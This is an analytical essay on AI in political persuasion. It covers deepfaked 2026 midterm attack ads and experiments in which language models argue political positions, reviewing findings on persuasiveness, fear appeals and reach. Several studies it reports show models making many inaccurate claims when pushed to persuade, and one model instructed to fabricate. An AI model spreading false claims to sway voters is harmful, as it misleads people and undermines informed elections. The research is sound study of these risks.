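American campaigns used AI on a much larger scale the following year. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found at least 164, costing just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Of these, 80% came from Republican candidates or groups that supported them, and 69% didn't disclose the use of AI.

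The total eventually reached $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That is more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. It is still a small share of total spending on campaign advertising, which *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) puts at more than $10 billion. The researchers found the ads partly through news coverage and disclaimers, so they are more likely to have missed subtle uses of AI than shocking ones.

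Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes some of the shocking ones.

- **Texas:** The campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate, showed his opponent James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis and defacing a Bible with crayons.
- **Michigan:** A political action committee put Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, in a fabricated family photo with a podcaster and four women in niqabs. Another scene showed him playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".
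- **Georgia:** A Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, having beauty treatments.
- **New York:** A Republican candidate for governor showed the Tooth Fairy running out of cash because of the cost of living.

The Michigan advertisement comes closest to a fear appeal, since it presents El-Sayed as an ally of people who want to harm Americans. The Georgia advertisement uses ridicule, and the Texas one combines ridicule with an appeal to religious voters' anger. All four attack someone, and none tries to make its own candidate look charismatic. In the Texas advertisement, the fake Talarico draws himself wearing a crown, which mocks the idea that he is an inspiring leader.

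Campaigns could invent frightening scenes long before AI. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, compares the Texas advertisement with *Daisy*, made for Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, in which a little girl picks petals from a flower before a nuclear explosion. *Daisy* ran only once as a paid advertisement but became famous. AI now lets campaigns put an opponent's face and voice into such scenes cheaply. Rahmanan also suggests that getting people to watch and share these advertisements may have become as important as changing their minds.

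The Democrats tried to turn the attacks to their advantage. In one advertisement, Talarico walked past television sets showing the Republican attacks and denied them one by one. Another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI". In a poll of 1,568 likely voters that Shuham cites, about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. This made Talarico's strategy reasonable, but people who disapprove of an advertisement can still be influenced by it.

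Republicans lost heavily in November, and Talarico won. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

The Texas result is evidence against the view that fake images of an opponent are overwhelmingly powerful. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because an advertisement can gain a candidate a point or two without changing who wins. There were other reasons for Paxton to lose. El País reported in September that more Republicans were calling his nomination a mistake and expected to lose the seat. Candidates who are behind may also be more willing to risk a shocking advertisement, which would make AI advertisements look less effective than they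 are.

A field experiment would be more informative than the election result. Governor Perry's campaign randomised where its advertisements ran in 2006, and a campaign could do the same with an AI-generated attack and a conventional one making the same accusation. Comparing the two would separate what AI contributed from the effect of attacking an opponent. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a study in which consumers tended to prefer human-made advertisements. AI might therefore make advertising cheaper without making each advertisement better.

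### AI-added emotion and bad arguments

Experimental evidence addresses the narrower question of whether emotional language added by AI makes people worse at noticing bad reasoning. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, started with 200 short arguments that people had written to illustrate fallacies. These included faulty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, and ad populum arguments, which treat popularity as proof.

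The researchers had four AI models rewrite the arguments to evoke an emotion such as fear, anger or enjoyment, while keeping the reasoning the same. Each argument was rewritten four times, giving 800 emotional versions. The models used emotionally loaded words, vivid imagery or a personal story. For example, one model wrote that being "sadly overweight" leads to a "heartbreakingly shortened lifespan".

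Three native English speakers in the US or UK, all with some higher education, read each of the 1,000 arguments. They chose the emotion they felt most strongly, if any, and named the fallacy or said there was none. They also rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Readers judged about 91% of the original arguments to be fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions. Chen and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises readers both for missing a type of fallacy and for seeing it where it isn't. The score fell by about 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48.

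However, readers rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, a fifth of what psychologists usually call a small effect. Most ratings were at the bottom of the scale, so readers rejected most of the arguments even when they couldn't say exactly what was wrong with them.

Some of the drop in detection may have come from models changing the reasoning as they rewrote, rather than from emotion. In an earlier check of eight models, the rewriting preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of cases. Whenever a model changed the reasoning, a reader who judged the new version correctly would have been marked wrong. The problem was probably smaller in the main experiment, because Chen and colleagues chose the models and techniques that did best.

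Readers who felt fear had an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for those who felt no particular emotion and 0.53 for those who felt enjoyment. They also found the arguments more convincing than unemotional readers did. This fits the idea that frightened people think less carefully, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign emotions. Someone who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to be afraid, so the poor reasoning may have caused the fear. Readers also reported fear less often than any other emotion, which makes its score less reliable.

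The experiment therefore gives the view limited support. AI can add emotion that makes it harder to identify what is wrong with a bad argument, but it didn't make people much more likely to accept the argument. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the AI versions with emotional versions written by people, so a human speechwriter might have done just as well, though much more slowly.

### Whether the impression outlasts the fake

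Someone who believes AI strengthens fear appeals can reply that much of this evidence concerns conscious judgments. Paxton's advertisement displayed a notice about AI after 20 seconds, and probably few viewers believed that Talarico really drew on a Bible with crayons. They might still come away associating him with contempt for religion, especially since the script used his past remarks. Similarly, *Daisy* could work without anyone believing that a real girl had died.

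An image can plausibly affect people who know it doesn't show real events, since Brader's pictures and music changed preferences without adding new claims. But this argument depends on the impression lasting, and the effect of Governor Perry's television advertisements had nearly vanished after a week.

Kruschinski and Votta say that fabricated images can leave lasting impressions even after someone debunks them. They don't test this themselves, but cite a 2025 study by Viorela Dan. According to its title, deepfakes have "noxious effects that are reducible through journalistic fact checks". A fact check that reduces the harm may still leave some behind, so the study could partly support their reply. But it also suggests that telling people an image is fake helps.

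Chen and colleagues offer more indirect evidence. Readers who enjoyed an argument were the best at spotting its fallacy, yet they found it more convincing than unemotional readers did. This suggests that people can see what is wrong with a message and still be drawn to it. But frightened readers were the worst at spotting fallacies, so the finding doesn't show that fear keeps its effect once readers recognize a fake.

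A better test would show people a frightening AI image of a candidate, tell a random half of them that it was fake, and ask all of them about the candidate a week later, along with a group that never saw the image. If the people who knew it was fake still thought worse of the candidate than this group did, then learning the truth would not have fully undone the image's effect.

Fake images could also weaken fear appeals in the long run. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt what is real. Kruschinski and Votta describe a related problem, the liar's dividend, in which politicians dismiss genuine evidence by claiming AI made it. If Marsh published a real photograph of patients waiting in a hospital corridor, the mayor could say it was fake, and some voters would believe him.

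## The view that AI persuades through information, not emotion

Elena Marsh's ambulance advertisement has 24 words and makes only two claims that a fact-checker could test. Viewers who think mayors have no power over hospitals will still think so when it ends. A chatbot for Marsh's campaign could ask viewers about their objections. It could then reply that the mayor sits on the health board, name two nearby towns whose mayors stopped similar closures, and answer the next objection.

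Some researchers think conversational AI persuades mainly because it can supply relevant facts on demand. If they are right, the template fits AI conversations poorly, because a campaign would gain more by giving people evidence than by frightening or inspiring them.

One reason to take this view seriously is a series of experiments, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which new information moved people's opinions in its direction, largely regardless of what they believed at the start. Political psychologists have often doubted that facts can do this, on the grounds that people defend whatever their side believes. A conversation also has room for far more information than an advertisement does, and the amount that AI can write seems to explain much of why it persuades people better than expert debaters do.

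### Eight prompts and 707 political positions

The main evidence comes from the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 language models, from small open ones such as Qwen1.5-0.5B to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The models argued for 707 political positions on subjects such as asylum, rail services and voter ID.

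The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a method. The table shows how much each method added to the basic prompt's effect on opinion, in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the three experiments. The last column gives the number of checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

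| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give new facts, studies and expert opinions | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other methods | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
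| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and listen before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Conversations moved opinions by 10.6 points with the information prompt and 8.3 points with the basic prompt, a 27% improvement. Stories and moral conviction are both on the list of charismatic tactics, but telling the model to use stories made no difference, and telling it to appeal to people's values made it slightly less persuasive.

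Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in persuasion. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the model rather than the prompt. In one test, they trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and raised the number of claims by a little over one per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between their experimental conditions, and 75% when counting only models that AI companies had already trained for general use.

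Persuasiveness can't depend only on the number of claims, though. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. The information prompt produced about 17 more claims than the basic one. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 5 points, but it added 2.8. Perhaps each additional claim adds less, or some kinds of claim are much more persuasive than others. For example, the claim that 60% of people support a policy can be checked, but it gives little reason to think the policy is good.

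Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. The information prompt included instructions to cite experts, use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". So the experiments show that the instructions worked as a whole, but give weaker evidence that the claims themselves were responsible.

### The cost to accuracy

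A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. For a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The models did worse when they had to supply more information. The table shows four models from the third experiment. The second figure in each cell is for the information prompt, and the first is for the other seven prompts.

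| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Effect on opinion (points) | How much people felt they had learned (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 | 66 → 72 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 | 71 → 80 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 | 67 → 79 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 | 66 → 75 |

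Every model became more persuasive and less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from roughly two inaccurate claims per conversation to about ten. The number of accurate claims also more than doubled.

One plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The experiments partly support him. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up whenever that would help it persuade, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccuracies were not more persuasive.

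The most persuasive combinations of model, training, prompt and personal data moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

But more persuasive models aren't always less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models the same general training, the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. A campaign that cared about accuracy could also have used the older GPT-4o, which became about two points more persuasive with the information prompt while 84% of its claims remained accurate. A campaign interested only in winning may have little reason to do so.

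### How false claims can persuade

Hardly anyone can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation. People may instead treat the many figures and studies as a sign that the AI knows the subject, much as they might trust a doctor who uses the right terms. If so, a false figure would persuade them as well as a true one that sounded equally precise.

According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, people sometimes weigh the arguments and sometimes rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Someone who hears that three towns reopened their emergency departments might think carefully about whether Millbrook could do the same. Someone else might conclude only that the chatbot is well informed. Both would move towards Marsh, and counting the chatbot's claims wouldn't show which of them had weighed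 the argument.

People's ratings of how much they had learned fit the second possibility. With the information prompt, more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate, yet people felt they had learned more from it than with the other prompts. Across all the prompts, how much people felt they had learned was also closely correlated with how far their views moved (r = 0.90, interval 0.55 to 1.00). However, people who have just changed their minds may say they learned a lot to justify the change.

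It is hard to conclude more from these data. Telling Llama to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so that test provides little evidence about what would happen if half the claims were false. Grok-3's accuracy fell much further, but it also made nearly three times as many claims, which could have offset any persuasiveness lost to the errors.

In these experiments, "information" means claims that someone could check, whether or not they are true. If Marsh's chatbot invented a study of ambulance delays, that study would still count as information. AI could therefore persuade voters through information and leave them worse informed.

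### Conversations about candidates

Facts about a candidate might do less to overcome voters' party loyalties than facts about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The system combined GPT-4o with a search model from Perplexity. The Canadian and Polish experiments used models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the Canadian one also used Meta's Llama.

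*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

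In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about the candidates' personalities. That counts against charismatic framing. They add that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The effect of Governor Perry's television advertisements faded much faster, although the comparison is loose because the experiments measured different things in different places.

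In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some of the models to persuade people without using facts or evidence. This is a more direct test of the view than adding facts, and Vargiu and Nai report that the AI was more persuasive when it gave specific evidence or examples. The results for how people said they would vote are mixed:

- **Canada, Pierre Poilievre (Conservative):** The conversations raised his support by 7.2 percentage points when the AI could use facts and by 2.5 points when it couldn't.
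- **Canada, Mark Carney (Liberal):** The conversations raised his support, and banning facts made no significant difference.
- **Poland, both candidates:** The conversations raised support for each of them, and again banning facts made no significant difference.

Vote choice is a coarse measure because people can come to like a candidate much more without changing their vote, so the experiments may have missed some differences. But AI still persuaded people when it was not allowed to use facts.

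When the models were banned from using facts, they also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and did less to answer objections in advance, so they may have been less persuasive because they argued worse in general. They also still made some factual claims. In Canada, they made enough checkable statements for the researchers to rate, and these were less accurate than when the models could use evidence freely. The pro-Poilievre AI's accuracy fell by about seven points out of 100.

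As in the British experiments, AI persuaded people despite making inaccurate claims. In all three countries, models supporting the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims than those supporting the left-leaning one. The gap was about 22 points between Trump and Harris but much smaller in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues found a similar American gap when they had 12 other models, including versions of Llama, Gemini and Grok, write opening replies. All the models had instructions to be fact-based, so such instructions don't ensure accuracy.

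### Against campaign advertisements

Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. That figure isn't directly comparable with a chatbot's ten points on a scale. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a fairer comparison by including AI conversations and an advertisement in the same experiment.

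They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in total. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of the models, and a control group watched something unrelated.

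The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI conversations raised it by 20.3. All four models did better than the video. An earlier study involving the same researchers found no significant difference between AI and advertisements, but it used an older model, Claude 3.5.

The other issue was raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, which the AI argued against. Its conversations moved 13.6% of people. Because of a technical fault, participants who should have seen an advertisement saw a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took a figure from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups. The advertisement's effect was 5.9 points after the adjustment and 9.7 before it, both lower than the figure for AI.

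AI beat one advertisement in a direct test and another in an indirect one, but neither comparison shows that it won because of information. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what anyone can say in a minute, and people could also ask questions and type out their own views. It is hard to say how much each of these helped. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage in much larger experiments.

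The comparison also gives both methods a captive audience. A campaign can show an advertisement to people who would rather watch something else, but a conversation requires someone willing to talk. Participants in these studies knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### The same prompt with newer models

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the information prompt was as useful as it had seemed, by copying it from Hackenburg and colleagues and comparing it with a plain instruction to persuade. In a second experiment, in November 2025, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 argue against participants' existing views. The figures below are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the AI's side.

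| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| **November 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

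On average across the models, the information prompt had no advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, had mixed results with Gemini, and made GPT much less persuasive. In the November experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt.

The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. In August, each figure had a standard error of about one percentage point, so gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. The November gains were larger but much more uncertain. GPT's loss in August is hard to attribute to chance, and it happened again in November with a newer model.

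This is awkward for the information view, because OpenAI's models had provided some of its best evidence. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5 had gained five points in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues can only speculate why, and suggest that the effect depends on the model. Newer models may already offer plenty of evidence when simply asked to be persuasive, so the information prompt would add little. But that wouldn't explain why GPT got worse. The plain prompt led to more appeals to moral values, so the information prompt may have displaced appeals that were working.

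The choice of issues may matter too. Chen and colleagues used two issues that Americans have argued about for years, while Hackenburg and colleagues used 707, many of them obscure. New facts are probably easier to find on an issue that people have hardly thought about. None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, so the results for Claude and GPT may not apply to their successors.

### Reading strategies from the conversations

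Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read small batches of conversations and propose explanations for why some worked better than others. They combined these explanations into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated how strongly each strategy featured in 4,790 conversations, from 1 to 5. A research assistant also rated 100 of the conversations, and those ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.2's for every strategy.

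The strategy most closely linked to persuasion was a call to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a state representative. Each extra point on the rating for this strategy was associated with a 0.38-point shift in opinion on a five-point scale. Challenging or rebutting the person was associated with a 0.33-point shift in the opposite direction. Citing sources, evidence and numbers was associated with almost no shift (0.01).

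The researchers didn't assign the strategies at random, so these figures don't show that campaigns should tell their chatbots to stop citing evidence and start asking for action. A chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to. It is likely to ask someone who writes "fair point, I hadn't thought of that" to contact a representative, while someone who keeps objecting will get more rebuttals. In both cases the person's attitude would have influenced the strategy, even if the strategy didn't change the person's mind.

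Chen and colleagues also compared conversations only with others that used the same model and prompt, and the figures hardly changed, so the pattern doesn't merely reflect differences between models such as Claude and Grok. But this comparison doesn't account for chatbots adapting to people, which can happen with any model and prompt. The near-zero result for evidence is equally hard to interpret. If sceptical people ask for more sources, evidence could be persuading them and still show no overall relationship with persuasion.

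The same problem affects evidence for the information view. Lin and colleagues had two models rate the use of 27 strategies, and the use of facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. They sensibly left out one strategy, responding to objections, because a chatbot can use it only when someone objects. But other strategies on their list may also depend on how the person responds. Randomly assigning prompts avoids this problem, so the disagreement over the information prompt deserves more weight than either set of ratings.

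### Whether anyone tested a fear appeal

None of the eight prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues used was a fear appeal. The closest was the debate prompt, which listed "crisis" among 13 rhetorical elements the model could combine. The storytelling prompt called for emotional details but also for an ending with positive change, so a model following it would be more likely to describe a hospital that was saved than a child who died on the way to one.

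Lin and colleagues' 27 strategies include stirring up anger and enthusiasm, but not fear. They also instructed their models to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". Vargiu and Nai report that emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive in these conversations, which is roughly what one would expect from models instructed to stay positive. Chen and colleagues' ten strategies include appealing to moral values and validating people's feelings, but none involves threats.

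In the experiments, the information prompt did better than storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing when models from 2024 and early 2025 used them in text conversations. This supports a narrower conclusion than "information beats emotion". Hackenburg and colleagues say the other three methods might work better for human speakers, since people may see AI as less empathetic. They also measured opinions, and the 2026 experiments on petition signing suggest that what changes people's opinions may not get them to act.

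A fear appeal can consist of facts. Suppose Marsh's chatbot tells a parent how many children the emergency department treated last winter, how long an ambulance would take to reach the next nearest department, and how the mayors of two nearby towns stopped similar closures. Hackenburg and colleagues would count each of these as a checkable claim. Witte would recognise severity, susceptibility and response efficacy in them. To separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the fear, researchers would have to keep the facts the same and vary how frighteningly they were presented, as Janis and Feshbach tried to do with tooth decay in 1953.

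## The view that volume and tailoring add little

Some researchers think AI will have only a small effect on elections, however many messages it writes and however closely it tailors them to each voter, because attention is scarce and loyalties are settled. Elena Marsh's chatbot might answer every objection well and still win few votes, because most people in Millbrook will never open it and many of those who do will already support her.

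*Misinformation reloaded?*, an early statement of this view, judged fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-generated misinformation to be overblown. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that chatbots can change opinions in experiments, but points out that researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots. Outside an experiment, a message has to compete for attention, and people discount what they hear from sources they distrust. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

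The best evidence for this view comes from before AI. Campaigns already had professional advertisements, personal data and large budgets, and researchers found that these had small effects on average.

### Forty-nine advertisements from 2016

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested presidential advertisements during the 2016 campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, they randomly divided a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans into groups. Some people watched one or two of that week's campaign advertisements, and others watched a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. In total, 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments on 49 advertisements.

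On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

A small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out. An advertisement that won over Independents but annoyed Republicans, for example, might have an average effect close to zero. Coppock and colleagues looked for such cancellation but found similarly small effects for Democrats, Republicans and Independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and in the primaries and the general election. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, which gives little reason to expect either threats or praise of a leader to be especially powerful. However, the researchers did not sort the advertisements by emotion, and an attack need not be frightening.

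They also point out that a few striking results could easily have misled people. Among the 59 estimates for candidate ratings, one was large and positive and three were clearly negative. If journals had published only those four, other researchers might have invented theories to explain why those advertisements worked or backfired. Brader's fear experiment was much smaller than any of these weekly experiments.

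However, the effects may not be uniformly small. The effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments. If this variation is real, roughly one advertisement in six raised support by 2.7 points or more, which would matter a great deal in a close race. But chance could also explain the variation (p = 0.07), so it is hard to know whether such advertisements exist, let alone whether AI could produce them reliably.

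### Canvassing, mail and online advertisements

Coppock and colleagues' participants had agreed to watch. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters as it normally would, and researchers compare them with voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* and found that contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose.

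Few of the 40 experiments gave precise estimates for personal contact, which one might expect to persuade best. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The new experiments increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

Contact many months before a general election often changed people's preferences, but the effect faded before they voted. The same methods usually didn't work close to election day. Campaigns had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't follow a party label. This fits the large effects Brader found in a primary.

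Kalla and Broockman explain the zero effect by considering two ways a campaign might persuade people. It can tell them something new, or it can make something they already know seem more important. By the end of a general election campaign, people have usually heard from the media whatever they care to remember. They have also heard how both sides frame the issues, so another leaflet about hospitals doesn't make hospitals seem much more important. Most voters agree with their own party on most issues, and few have a reason to abandon it.

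A campaign might gain little by using AI to send more of the same messages, even if its opponent had no AI. In the experiments, an opponent who didn't know which voters the researchers had assigned to receive a canvasser would have reached both groups about equally. The treated voters therefore heard more from one side than the untreated voters did, but their choices still didn't change on average. This is evidence against the idea that campaign messages have little effect only because rival campaigns cancel each other out.

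Kalla and Broockman don't dispute that campaigns can raise turnout, or that a candidate may win or lose votes by changing position. They also had less evidence about television and online advertising than about mail, phone calls and canvassing.

Later studies of online advertising also found little effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where Facebook and Instagram advertisements ran before the 2018 US midterms. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times but had only a small effect on the Democrats' share of the vote. In a larger experiment, summarised in Giglietto's *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarised they were or what they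 did.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

Ben Tappin's December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers had concentrated on the wrong quantity. Tappin, a lead author on the experiments on 707 political positions, accepts that AI can persuade. But Tappin argues that a message's total impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it changes each of them, and that reach varies far more. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content does, while very persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones.

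The AI experiments fit the second half of this claim. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than static messages, and the information prompt added 27% to the effect of the basic one. Larger models also helped, but Vargiu and Nai report that gaining about 1.6 points took ten times as much computing power. A campaign would welcome any of these improvements, but none of them doubles the effect, whereas a post that spreads widely can easily reach a hundred times its usual audience.

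Suppose Millbrook has 40,000 voters, and Marsh can either invite all of them to talk to her chatbot or show 30,000 of them her ambulance advertisement. The votes she gains equal the number of people she reaches, times the share who pay attention, times the effect on each person who does. In the table, the advertisement's effect per person is the 2016 average, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Chatbot | Advertisement |
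|---|---|---|
| People reached | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who take part or pay attention | 1% | 50% |
| People who take part or pay attention | 400 | 15,000 |
| Effect on vote choice | 10 points | 0.7 points |
| Votes gained | 40 | 105 |

The chatbot is about 14 times as persuasive per person as the advertisement but wins fewer than half as many votes. If Marsh's team doubled its persuasiveness to 20 points, the chatbot would win 80 votes, still fewer than the advertisement. If the team instead got 3% of voters to use the existing chatbot, it would win 120.

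Doubling either number has the same effect on the total, so the argument depends on which is easier to change. The effect on vote choice can rise at most tenfold, from 10 points to 100, at which point the chatbot would be converting everyone. The share who take part could easily be 0.1% or 10%. The example also assumes the 400 people are typical voters. If most of them already support Marsh, the chatbot has fewer votes to win.

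In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading people with chatbots. They used the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots running Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates once people had received the message. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video by a teacher each kept a little over half their effect after five weeks.

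The researchers then ran simulations that included the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. With $10,000, Marsh could persuade 100 people by traditional methods or 135 to 208 with a chatbot, if enough people would talk to it. Chen and colleagues think finding enough people is the main obstacle, because a campaign can buy more advertising much more easily than it can get more people to chat.

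Newer models have since persuaded people more than advertisements did in experiments, which has probably made chatbots even cheaper per person persuaded. But being more persuasive doesn't make anyone more willing to start a conversation with one, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) notes that the conditions in which AI persuades best may be the hardest to achieve in the real world.

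### Whether more messages add up

Using AI to produce far more political posts and advertisements may not increase exposure much, because people won't have more time to read them. Suppose a Millbrook resident sees 20 political posts a day, ten from each campaign. If both campaigns publish ten times as much, the resident will probably still see about 20 posts, ten from each side.

If only Marsh's campaign does this, and the platform picks posts at random from everything available, about 18 of the 20 will be hers. Real platforms don't pick at random, and they may show people less from an account that posts very heavily. But the example suggests that volume should matter most when one side posts much more than the other. That conclusion depends on 18 of Marsh's posts persuading a reader more than ten would, which nobody has firmly established.

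In three experiments reported in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang had 1,488 undecided American voters use simulated versions of Google search, Twitter and Alexa. They found that repeated exposure to content with the same bias produced larger and larger shifts in voting preferences. This is the most direct evidence against the view that volume adds little. However, undecided voters are the easiest to move, and in a real election they would also hear from the other side. Chong and Druckman, by contrast, found that repeating a frame made little difference.

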